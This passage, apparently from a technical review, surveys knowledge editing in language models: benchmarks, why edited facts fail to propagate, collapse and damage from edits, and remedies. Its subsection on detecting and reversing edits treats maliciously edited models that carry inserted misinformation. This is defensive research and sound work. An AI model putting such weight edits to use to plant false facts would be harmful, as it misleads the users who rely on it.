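*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether related facts change with an edit. It contains 2,000 facts that were new to Wikidata, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. For the random and popular facts, the researchers replaced the true object with a false one of the same type. Edits have roughly 19 to 27 test questions on average, all within two steps of the edited subject or object.

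One edit, for example, gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in percent, on four of the six tests, averaged over the three groups of facts.

| Test | What should hold after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition with the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
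| Composition with another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Another test, called preservation, checks that Prince keeps his existing siblings. The last test uses an alias, Prince Roger Nelson, and accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. The alias in this example contains the original name, which may make the test easier and explain why accuracy was high despite the failures on synonyms.

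Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This selection favours the editing methods, but the three tested had low average scores, between 38% and 66% across models and groups of facts. ROME did better in larger models.

On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so an edit requires more changes.

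They also examined 200 of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5% it produced a wrong object or unrelated text. So in most failures the edit did change the related answer, but not to the right one.

Cohen and colleagues compared the editors with a much simpler method, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On average, this method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. LLaMA can therefore work out many of these consequences when the prompt states the new fact, so the weakness lies largely in how ROME stores the fact. Even with prompting, GPT-3 scored only 33.3% on logical generalisation for recent facts, partly because it often declined to answer.

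*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts it implies. It describes logical generalisation as the most challenging category in RippleEdits, because the model has to combine the new fact with its existing chains of reasoning.

### MQuAKE: questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tests longer chains. Each question in the benchmark depends on two to four linked facts from Wikidata, one or more of which change. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

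The larger part, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 questions with invented edits, and the researchers took 3,000 of these questions for their experiments. They used only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. The table gives their results in percent, with the edits for each question made separately.

| Editor on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-step question | Multi-step question, reasoning step by step |
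|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After a MEMIT edit, GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain for 91.3% of the questions but correctly answered only 7.0% of all the questions. The unedited model, which also had trouble linking facts it knew, answered 40.5%, so editing cut accuracy by more than four-fifths. The scoring is generous, because each question is asked in three wordings and one correct answer is enough.

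Results were similar for real changes. MQuAKE-T, the other part of MQuAKE, has 1,868 questions about facts that changed between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a country's head of government. GPT-J answered 34.3% of them before editing and 0.3% after ROME. Asking the edited model to reason step by step raised the score to 11.3% with ROME and from 16.0% to 38.2% with MEND, which suggests that an edited model can use a new fact more easily once it has written it down.

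Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which stores the edits as text and leaves the model unchanged. It splits a question into smaller ones and has the model answer each. For each answer, it retrieves the most similar stored edit and prompts the model to check whether the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the MQuAKE-CF questions when it stored the edits for one question at a time, and 14.2% when it stored the edits for all 3,000. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model, the figures were 52.1% and 30.9%.

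Researchers have since found weaknesses in tests of this kind:

- A right final answer can come from wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore adds a stricter score, which counts a question only if every intermediate answer is correct.
- Some of the edits in the 3,000-question subset conflicted with one another. Zhong and colleagues corrected this in September 2024, so earlier results for large batches may not be comparable with later ones.
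- Some benchmarks phrase the question as a sentence to complete, padded with details that steer the model towards the answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) criticises this in the KnowEdit benchmark and prefers full questions, as people would ask them.

### Why an edited fact does not join a chain

Hase and colleagues showed that the choice of which layer to edit hardly affects whether ROME can insert a fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* finds that this choice does affect whether the model can use the fact in a chain of reasoning. Earlier research suggests that a model answering "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" first identifies the building, the Burj Khalifa, in its early layers and then looks up the country in later ones.

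Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and the model is then asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The question doesn't name the building, so the edit can take effect only after the model has worked out which building is meant. If the edit is in layer 5, the model probably identifies the building too late for the edit to help. The paper calls this problem "hopping too late". An edit to the first fact, which building is the tallest, should instead be in an early layer.

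The scores for GPT-J on MQuAKE's two-step questions fit this account. The test prompt asked for a direct answer with no written reasoning.

| Layers edited with ROME | Edit changes the first fact (240 questions) | Edit changes the second fact (359 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 |

The last row shows the paper's remedy, which writes the same fact into six layers. It raised the average of the two columns from 16.1% for layer 5 to 31.6%, and all of the gain came from edits to the second fact. But on CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and fluency fell from 620.9 to 289.8, which means the model's text had become very repetitive.

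### Overfitting to the target

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, found another reason for the failures, which they call editing overfit. The model learns to produce the target object whenever the prompt resembles the edit. For example, if an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the edited model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended.

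The paper's benchmark, EVOKE, has four kinds of question to which the target object is never the right answer. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that GPT-J assigns to the target object. LTI (Learn the Inference) is the paper's proposed remedy.

| Question, after the Microsoft edit | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps: which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27 | 41.03 | 11.12 |
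| Same subject: when was Microsoft founded? | 0.63 | 54.15 | 10.18 |
| Same relation: who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| The new fact, then a question about Amazon's founder | 4.60 | 26.13 | 8.93 |

Because ROME's key contains no information about the relation, the edit pushes the model towards "Steve Jobs" for almost any question that names Microsoft. A question about Amazon is mostly unaffected because it has a different key. Plain fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to the whole prompt, overfitted to the relation as well as the subject. It gave the target object an average probability of 56.46% on questions such as who founded Amazon.

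ROME did pass on some of the new information. On multi-step questions, the average probability of the right answer rose from 5.20% to 17.96%, and that of the old answer fell from 12.61% to 3.65%. But the right answer was more probable than the target object in only 34.91% of cases.

Common remedies for overfitting helped little. Training MEMIT on extra rewordings of the new fact made the problem worse, apparently because it taught the model to give the target object whatever the wording of the prompt. Adding other true facts about the same subject did help.

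LTI changes the target that ROME searches for. It first puts the new fact into the unedited model's prompt and records a hidden state at the subject's last token in a later layer, along with the model's predictions for the next word. It then searches for a value vector that makes the edited model match both without the fact in the prompt. This doubled the share of multi-step questions in which the right answer was more probable than the target object, to 69.83%, but lowered the score on reworded prompts by three points. The right answer became no more probable, at 17.17%. LTI therefore removed much of the interference but did not make the model better at working out the consequence.

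### Teaching a fact through a story

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that training on isolated statements causes the problem, because the model never has to use the new fact. Their method trains it to do so:

1. Another language model writes a short background story that explains the new fact. For example, the story may describe how Robert Sterling became the head of McDonald's.
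2. The unedited model proposes facts that it already knows about the same things, such as the company's slogan, and turns them into questions that depend on the new fact. One such question asks for the slogan of the company that Sterling leads.
3. A teacher, which is the same model with the story in its prompt, answers the questions.
4. A student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions, usually without the story. The training changes only a LoRA add-on.

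They tested the method on Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They used a version of MQuAKE-CF from which they had removed illogical edits and questions that the unedited model couldn't answer, and they made all the edits together. The table gives percent accuracy for direct answers and for answers after written reasoning.

| Method | Edited fact, direct | Edited fact, after reasoning | Multi-step question, direct | Multi-step question, after reasoning |
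|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 28.9 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded questions | 100 | 99.3 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Stories, trained on final answers | 98.6 | 72.3 | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Stories, trained on reasoning and answers | – | 97.9 | – | 83.0 |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit lost most of their edits when the model reasoned before answering. Gao and colleagues found a likely cause in the reasoning of a version of their own model trained only on final answers. It recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional, and reverted to its pre-edit answer. Training on the reasoning as well as the answers largely prevented this. On more realistic edits, such as a new company head, training on final answers alone was enough.

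The training questions matter as much as the stories. When they asked only for the edited fact, with the same teacher and student, the model correctly answered 60.8% of the multi-step questions after reasoning, compared with 83.0% before this change. Replacing the stories with bare statements also lowered the scores, and the teacher then sometimes reasoned as though it had to accept the new fact for the sake of the task.

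The method trains on multi-step questions, which makes a high score on a multi-step test less surprising. Gao and colleagues checked this with question forms that did not occur in training, and the score stayed at 82.8%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell from 96.5% to 87.1%, and the researchers saw the model apply new facts where they didn't belong. Correcting a fact this way also takes much longer than with ROME, since every fact needs a story, a set of questions and a round of training.

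### Which consequences ought to follow?

All these tests depend on knowing the right answer after an edit. That is easy when the question is which country a tower in Paris is in, but other cases are less clear. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, whose country of residence would probably change if he moved to another team, but wouldn't have to. They concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

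In 2024, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues centred their argument in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* on this. They treat editing as a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution. The paper lists twelve open problems with the definition of the task, the design of benchmarks, and the assumption that language models have editable beliefs.

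One problem is that many possible worlds are compatible with the same edit, as the WALL-E question in MQuAKE shows. James Watt, the Scottish engineer, died in 1819, and WALL-E came out in 2008. If James Watt created the film, perhaps the engineer lived two centuries later, or perhaps the creator is another man of the same name, in which case nothing follows about the University of Glasgow. The benchmark's answer is right only if every other fact about Watt stays the same, which the edit doesn't specify.

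Another problem is that an editing method has to apply every requested edit. A rational person who reads that the official language of Japan is Swedish would weigh the claim against what they already know and probably reject it. An editing test counts Qwen3's return to its earlier belief about Thaw's marriage as a failure, although a careful reader would do something similar.

These objections apply to consequences that are only probable, where a benchmark with one correct answer can mark a sensible response as wrong. They do not excuse most of the failures above, such as giving "Steve Jobs" as the name of a college, which is wrong on any reasonable view of belief revision.

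To judge such cases, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the right probabilities are known. They generated a training text from Wikidata facts, some of them statistically linked, and trained a small language model on it. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, can then calculate how likely each statement should be before and after an edit. Suppose 70% of the people in the text who attended one school are lawyers, and 10% of those who attended another. Editing a person's school from the first to the second should lower the probability that they are a lawyer from about 70% to about 10%, if the text contains nothing else about their job.

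The edited language model learned the requested fact, but its probabilities for related statements did not change as the Bayesian reasoner's did. The experiment used a small model and simple text, so it doesn't measure how far a large model would deviate from the ideal. Nobody can calculate the ideal answer in the same way for a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody has specified how the facts in that text are linked.

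## What damage do edits do to the rest of the model?

A factual edit often fails to change the answers that follow from it. It can also change unrelated answers, because ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning all write new facts into weights that the model uses for other purposes. Most single edits do little harm, but the harm grows with the number of edits, and some edited models can no longer write coherent text.

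### Spill-over from one edit

A ROME edit also affects subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key. Meng and colleagues measured only a small drop on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, but these prompts never mention the edit and may miss some of the effect on other subjects.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced CounterFact+, a harder version of CounterFact that puts the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. Suppose an edit changes a French speaker's mother tongue to English. The prompt states this new fact, followed by "The native language of Montesquieu is" for the model to complete. The added text can shift an edited model's answer towards "English". The false statement may also mislead an unedited model, so the edited model should be compared with the same model before the edit. The paper also proposes measuring how far the whole probability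 distribution moves, since "French" can remain the top answer while losing much of its probability.

Edits are more likely to damage other facts about the edited subject than facts about different subjects, as the overfitting tests by Zhang and colleagues showed. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts cover only different subjects, so a good specificity score does not rule out this damage.

### Single edits that wreck a model

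In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert one fact into GPT-J, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model could no longer write coherent text, and its scores on three standard tasks fell almost to the level of random guessing.

To look for more such cases, they made separate CounterFact edits and measured each edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences, which is low for an undamaged model. Most edits hardly changed it, but a few raised it enormously, and the 30 models with the highest perplexity also did much worse on commonsense and word-prediction tasks. They also found such edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Edits from zsRE caused no such failures in GPT-J.

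The usual measures of an edit can miss damage to the rest of the model. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, the edit passed the specificity test. But perplexity rose to 6,275, compared with about 69 for the unedited model, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice commonsense test, was 54.6%. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters to Toronto failed the specificity test but left perplexity at 68 and PIQA accuracy at 70.8%. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest checking perplexity after each edit, which takes much less compute than running a full set of benchmarks.

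The collapse is caused by a mismatch in ROME's released code, which combines an averaged key with the key from the bare prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains why this mismatch does serious harm only in rare cases. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator of the update averaged 9.60 for normal edits but 0.04 for the edits that wrecked the model, which made those updates far too large.

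In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these edits had a one-word subject that was also the first token of the prompt. The first token cannot take in information from any other token, and its key differs sharply from the key the same word has after other text. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B avoid the problem because they insert a special marker before the prompt. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 7B collapsed for only 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact records, all with subjects that end in a full stop, and the researchers have no explanation for these.

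Using the averaged key throughout limited the highest perplexity among these edits to 70.71 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 26,085 for the released code. But the model rarely produced the new fact after the corrected edits (5.19% efficacy), because the test prompts still began with the subject. Adding a short random text before the test prompts raised efficacy to 100%, though generalisation reached only 16.88%.

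### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

In early 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested what happens when edits accumulate. The study took four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and wrote each set into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. At regular intervals, it tested whether the model still recalled earlier edits and could still do four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

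With ROME, the model declined slowly at first. Almost every new edit succeeded, but neighbouring facts changed more often and task scores slipped. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit erased almost all the earlier ones and made the model fail at all four tasks. The paper calls these disabling edits. They did the same damage to the model when applied as the first edit, and they changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did.

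The mismatch in the code explains many of these sudden failures. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J with r-ROME, the corrected version, and the model did not collapse. The updates grew smoothly and stayed orders of magnitude smaller than ROME's. The early results on ROME were therefore partly due to a software error.

MEMIT also collapsed, for a different reason. When it was used to write 2,000 facts into GPT-J one by one in the 2024 study, the model abruptly began to forget earlier edits after about 1,400. The facts that triggered this did not cause the same harm when they were edited first, which suggests that the cause was accumulated change rather than a few harmful facts. GPT-J kept its scores on the four tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost its ability to detect paraphrases well before the sudden collapse.

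The choice of facts also affects how soon a model breaks. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues collected the CounterFact edits that had each been enough to make a model collapse, and applied them in sequence with fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. For nearly every combination of editor and model, the model collapsed within dozens of edits.

### Loss of general abilities

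Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured damage on a wider range of eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, dialogue and summarisation. They edited GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-weight LLaMA models with zsRE facts. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as ROME edits accumulated. Larger batches of edits with MEND and MEMIT also lowered most scores. The most damaging method was KN, which changes a few neurons linked to a fact. A single KN edit cut LLaMA's scores to nearly zero on every task.

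The problem persists in tests on newer models, but its size depends heavily on the editor. Jeong and colleagues wrote 3,000 CounterFact facts into two models from 2024. General ability is again the average score on five standard tasks, and UltraEdit is another recent editor.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B, efficacy | Llama 3 8B, general ability | Qwen 2.5 7B, efficacy | Qwen 2.5 7B, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
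| Unedited | 0.87 | 62.11 | 1.02 | 54.75 |
| ROME | 15.42 | 17.52 | 0.00 | 16.12 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 25.46 | 0.00 | 17.53 |
| UltraEdit | 35.85 | 60.80 | 40.98 | 54.39 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 41.92 | 99.63 | 50.05 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 60.77 | 99.60 | 50.48 |

UltraEdit preserved general ability but stored fewer than half the facts. ROME and AlphaEdit badly damaged both models, and neither stored any facts in Qwen by the end. The damage also depended on the dataset. LocFT-BF left Llama 3's general ability almost unchanged at 62.10 on zsRE but lowered it by 20 points on CounterFact. CounterFact's false edits conflict with what the model has learned, which may be why they do more harm.

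Models that process images have the same problem. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that performance degraded rapidly when they made edits in sequence.

### Why the damage builds up

Overlapping keys account for part of the gradual decline. One edit may change an unrelated key's output only slightly, but over thousands of edits these small changes can add up and alter the answer. They also affect the vectors passed to later layers, even though those layers have not changed. *Model Editing at Scale* attributes collapse to the resulting mismatch between layers.

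The edited weights also drift quickly from their original values. Gu and colleagues found that one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 20.0% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7%, and 15 edits changed 72.8% of them by that much.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives how the size of the matrix changes. Take ROME's update with C replaced by the identity matrix, and let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squared entries of W. For the edit that follows W_old, ROME's formula gives

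‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²,

where k is the key, v_old is the value that the matrix returns for it before the edit, and v_new is the value that the edit requires. In the two-input example from the ROME section, the key (1, 1) returned (1, 1) and should return (3, 1). The squared lengths of the values are 2 and 10, and that of the key is 2, so ‖W‖² rises by 8/2 = 4, from 2 to 6.

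The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. If that difference stays proportional to the matrix's squared size, the growth is exponential, and this pattern appeared in the paper's sequential editing experiments. The linear limit derived by Liu and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the gap between the required and current values stays bounded.

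The damage depends on where an edit changes the weights as well as how much. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B into rank-one parts. The model's general abilities depend mostly on the parts with the largest singular values, and repeated edits gradually distort those parts. This would explain why edits also harm performance on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

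### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the damage in an artificial world whose facts they controlled. The world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three rings that each contain all the entities in a different order. Each fact is about which entity lies one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another, which gives eight relations per ring and 24 in total. They trained a two-layer transformer on random paths through these facts, and its hidden states took on the same ring structure.

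The researchers then used ROME to change individual facts, such as which entity stands one step clockwise of another. Each edit targeted one ring. They gave the editor facts from a second ring as examples of what to preserve, and used the third to test for damage elsewhere. They also tested facts that the model had never seen but could work out, such as an anticlockwise neighbour from the matching clockwise fact.

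The edits distorted the hidden states of many entities besides the edited one, and sometimes destroyed the ring. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. The model became worse at recalling facts from training and at inferring new ones. The distortion grew with the distance around the ring between the old neighbour and the new one.

Facts about a ring are unusually interdependent. Changing one clockwise neighbour means several other facts must change too, so no model could accept the edit and leave the rest as they were without contradiction. A tower's location constrains fewer other facts, so editing it might do less harm. But Nishi and colleagues also saw the distortion when they corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly, so the contradiction cannot be the whole explanation.

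The effect also appeared in pre-trained Llama and Mamba models, whose hidden states for the days of the week form a ring. Edits to the order of the days distorted the ring in a similar way. A preliminary test on countries and their cities, which form a tree, gave comparable results. These tests support the mechanism but do not measure how much of the damage it causes in the tests on large models.

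### Why do results for MEMIT disagree?

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite verdicts on MEMIT. Both are unreviewed preprints with a single author.

Singh wrote facts one after another into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, retention of earlier edits and specificity both fell to zero within 25 edits. With MEMIT on GPT-J, both remained perfect at every checkpoint he recorded. He had previously argued that all weight editing degrades under repetition, but after this test he narrowed the claim to ROME.

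Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts into Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, then tested the edited models on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%. LoRA edited one fact at a time, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit edited in batches of 100. Three of the five model-method pairings fell to about the guessing level: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.50%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.25%) and LoRA with aggressive settings on Mistral (21.25%). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and specificity looked normal. MEMIT on Qwen lowered the MMLU score only from 62.75% to 60.50%.

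The table sets these results beside the others on MEMIT.

| Test | Model | Edits with MEMIT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | GPT-J | One by one, in a test where ROME failed by the 25th | All earlier edits retained |
| *Model Editing at Scale* | GPT-J | 2,000, one by one | Sudden forgetting after about 1,400 |
| *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* | GPT-J | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9% efficacy, fluency almost unchanged |
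| Anand | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 in batches of 100 | MMLU 60.50%, from 62.75% |
| Anand | Mistral 7B | 1,000 in batches of 100 | MMLU 24.25%, equal to guessing |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One after another | Failure after 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 in one batch | Still worked |

Whether edits are made in one batch or one at a time explains most of the disagreement between the tests. MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in a single batch, but when facts are added one at a time, failure begins after one or two thousand. Singh's perfect scores come from the start of such a sequence.

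The damage also depends on the model. In Anand's test, editing the same 1,000 facts with MEMIT left Qwen 2.5 intact but destroyed Mistral. In the comparison by Yang, Tang and colleagues, MEMIT harmed Llama 3 much more than Qwen 2.5. Nobody has shown how to predict which models will withstand editing.

One of Anand's findings is weaker because the results also depend on the settings. He ran AlphaEdit on Qwen three times, with the same edits in different orders, and MMLU was 27.50%, 24.50% and 51.75%. With batches of 200 instead of 100 it was 57.50%, and with batches of 50 it was 22.75%. To save time, he also estimated the matrix of ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. A poorer estimate could leave some important directions unprotected, so AlphaEdit and MEMIT may do better with the standard settings. The finding that edit success can stay perfect in a ruined model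 does not depend on these choices.

Singh found that ROME fails early, which fits the original MEMIT paper, where ROME also degraded within a few dozen edits. The 2024 study found that ROME collapsed later, probably in part because it used the lenient efficacy test, whereas Singh counted an answer as correct only if the model's text contained it.

### Damage to how a model weighs evidence

Many deployed systems retrieve documents and put them in the prompt, and the model then has to choose between a document and its own memory. Anand tested whether editing alters this choice for facts that no edit touched. He used 174 questions that the unedited Qwen model answered correctly and confidently, and wrote four passages for each. One agreed with the model, one gave a different answer as a genuine update, one stated the different answer as a plain falsehood, and one backed it with unsupported authority.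 For each passage he calculated

M = log P(different answer) − log P(the model's own answer).

A large negative M means the model keeps to its own answer, and a large positive M means it prefers the other one. In the unedited model, M varies widely between facts because the model resists a false passage much more strongly on some facts than on others.

MMLU stayed at exactly 62.75% after 1,000 edits with a cautious LoRA, whose settings Anand chose only for edit success and specificity. But with plain false passages, the standard deviation of M across facts fell by 36%, compared with 2% for random weight changes of about the same size. Whether the edited model accepted a passage therefore depended less on which fact the passage was about.

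A narrower spread need not cause errors. If every value of M shrank by the same proportion, the model would still be most confident about the same facts. Anand therefore ranked the model's decisions by the size of M and calculated the error rate as the model answered more of them, starting with the most confident. The average of these error rates rose by 0.107 with the cautious LoRA and by 0.005 with the random changes. MEMIT raised it by a similar 0.102, even though the LoRA mostly made the model less likely to accept a passage and MEMIT made it more likely to.

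The effect also appeared in question answering with retrieval. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, which is much harsher than normal use. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT.

The cautious LoRA damaged more than this ability. MMLU did not change, but perplexity roughly tripled, from 9.80 to 28.96. Random changes that brought perplexity to 25.97 raised the average error by 0.088, not far below the LoRA's 0.107, although they also cut MMLU to 37.25%. On Mistral, the same LoRA raised the average error by 0.047 to 0.149, depending on the order of the edits. These results show that a model can pass the usual editing tests and keep its MMLU score while handling evidence worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

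### What the remedies recover

The simplest remedy is to shrink each update. Gu and colleagues developed RECT, which calculates an update as usual, keeps the 40% of its entries that change the weights most in relative terms, and sets the rest to zero. This kept more than 94% of efficacy and generalisation, slightly improved specificity, and better preserved summarisation and question answering. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and they did not test whether RECT still helps with many more edits. Liu and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would, because they show that regularising an update after calculating it, as RECT does, does not change how fast their upper limits on weight growth rise.

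KLOD, the fine-tuning method by Jeong and colleagues, limits changes in the model's output instead of its weights. After 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unedited model on prompts unrelated to the edits, where the model predicts the answer. The divergence was 1.13 with KLOD and 10.14 with LocFT-BF.

KLOD preserved general ability much better than LocFT-BF on Llama 3, losing 1.3 points while LocFT-BF lost 20. On Qwen 2.5 the difference was negligible, with KLOD scoring 50.48 and LocFT-BF 50.05. Most neighbouring answers still changed in both models, so Jeong and colleagues say that KLOD reduces the damage without eliminating it.

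AlphaEdit's null-space constraint protects only the directions that appear in a sample of ordinary text, usually Wikipedia. *Moir* finds that mathematical and programming ability collapses much earlier than encyclopedic knowledge under both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Wikipedia contains little mathematics or programming, so the directions they need go largely unprotected. The researchers tested this with 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, whose training data are public. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of that data raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.2% to 48.5%, and on a programming test from 14.0% to 23.8%.

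Developers rarely have access to the training data of the models they edit, and later training also changes which directions a model uses. Moir therefore has the model write its own sample, starting each text from one random token. This takes about two hours per model. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in a batch, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with the self-written sample and 10.9% with a Wikipedia sample.

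The protection still fails after enough edits. On OLMo-2 with the self-written sample, a combined score for the abilities that edits should leave intact was 0.908 after 1,000 edits and 0.155 after 5,000. The remedy delays collapse by protecting more of the space, but this leaves fewer directions free for new facts.

### Detecting and reversing edits

Someone could publish a model they have edited to insert misinformation. A user who downloads it may not have the original weights or know which fact to check. Youssef and colleagues designed their methods for this situation, working mostly with single ROME or r-ROME edits.

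EditScope infers an edit's target object from the edited matrix. To build it, researchers made 600 edits and trained one layer of the model to output the correct object when each edited matrix was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the matrix was the only source of information. The trained model could then name the target object for new edits, including edits to relations that were not in the training data. For those unseen relations, accuracy was 99.7% for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 87.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. EditScope recovers only the object, so an investigator who learns that someone inserted "Paris" must still find out which subject it belongs to.

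A reversal method that deletes the strongest rank-one parts of the edited matrix removes false facts more reliably than it restores true ones. With 15 parts deleted, only 6.5% of edits remained in Llama 3 and 24.5% in Qwen 2.5, but a larger share of the original answers failed to return. The number of parts to delete also differs between models. Deleting one was usually enough in GPT-2 XL but restored only 5% of the original answers in Llama 3.

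Deleting strong parts could also harm the model's general abilities, which *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* links to those same parts. Youssef and colleagues report that their reversal method extends to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and to batches and sequences of edits, though their main results concern single edits.

A developer who has kept the original weights can restore them, but this removes the wanted edits along with the unwanted ones. With an editor that stores edits in an external memory, the developer can delete them individually. In Singh's INLAY, deleting one row from its table removes one edit, and the model's output is identical to the original's whenever no stored edit applies.

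## Why does a preference fit badly into a fact tuple?

An edited model often fails to use the new fact in related answers. This matters more for preferences, because people rarely ask a model to recite their tastes and usually want suggestions that suit them.

### Storing a taste and acting on it

"Alice likes hiking" can be written as the fact tuple (Alice, likes, hiking), and an edit has stored it if the model completes "Alice likes" with "hiking". Acting on the preference is a different task. When Alice asks "What should I do this weekend?", a good answer might name a trail, or suggest a museum if the forecast is bad.

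Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, treat personalisation as model editing. Their benchmark, UPQA, covers more than 1,000 preferences drawn from artificial personas, with four questions for each. For a hiker, the questions are "What's my hobby?", a rewording of it, "What should I do this weekend?" and "Any gear I should buy for my hobby?" The first two test whether the model can recall the stored fact, and the last two test whether it can act on it.

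ROME's equations suggest why acting on a preference is harder. An edit changes the module's output only for keys that resemble the edited key k*, which here would come from the word "hobby". The weekend question doesn't contain that word, so the edit should have little effect on it. The gear question does, but the stored answer, "hiking", is not a piece of gear.

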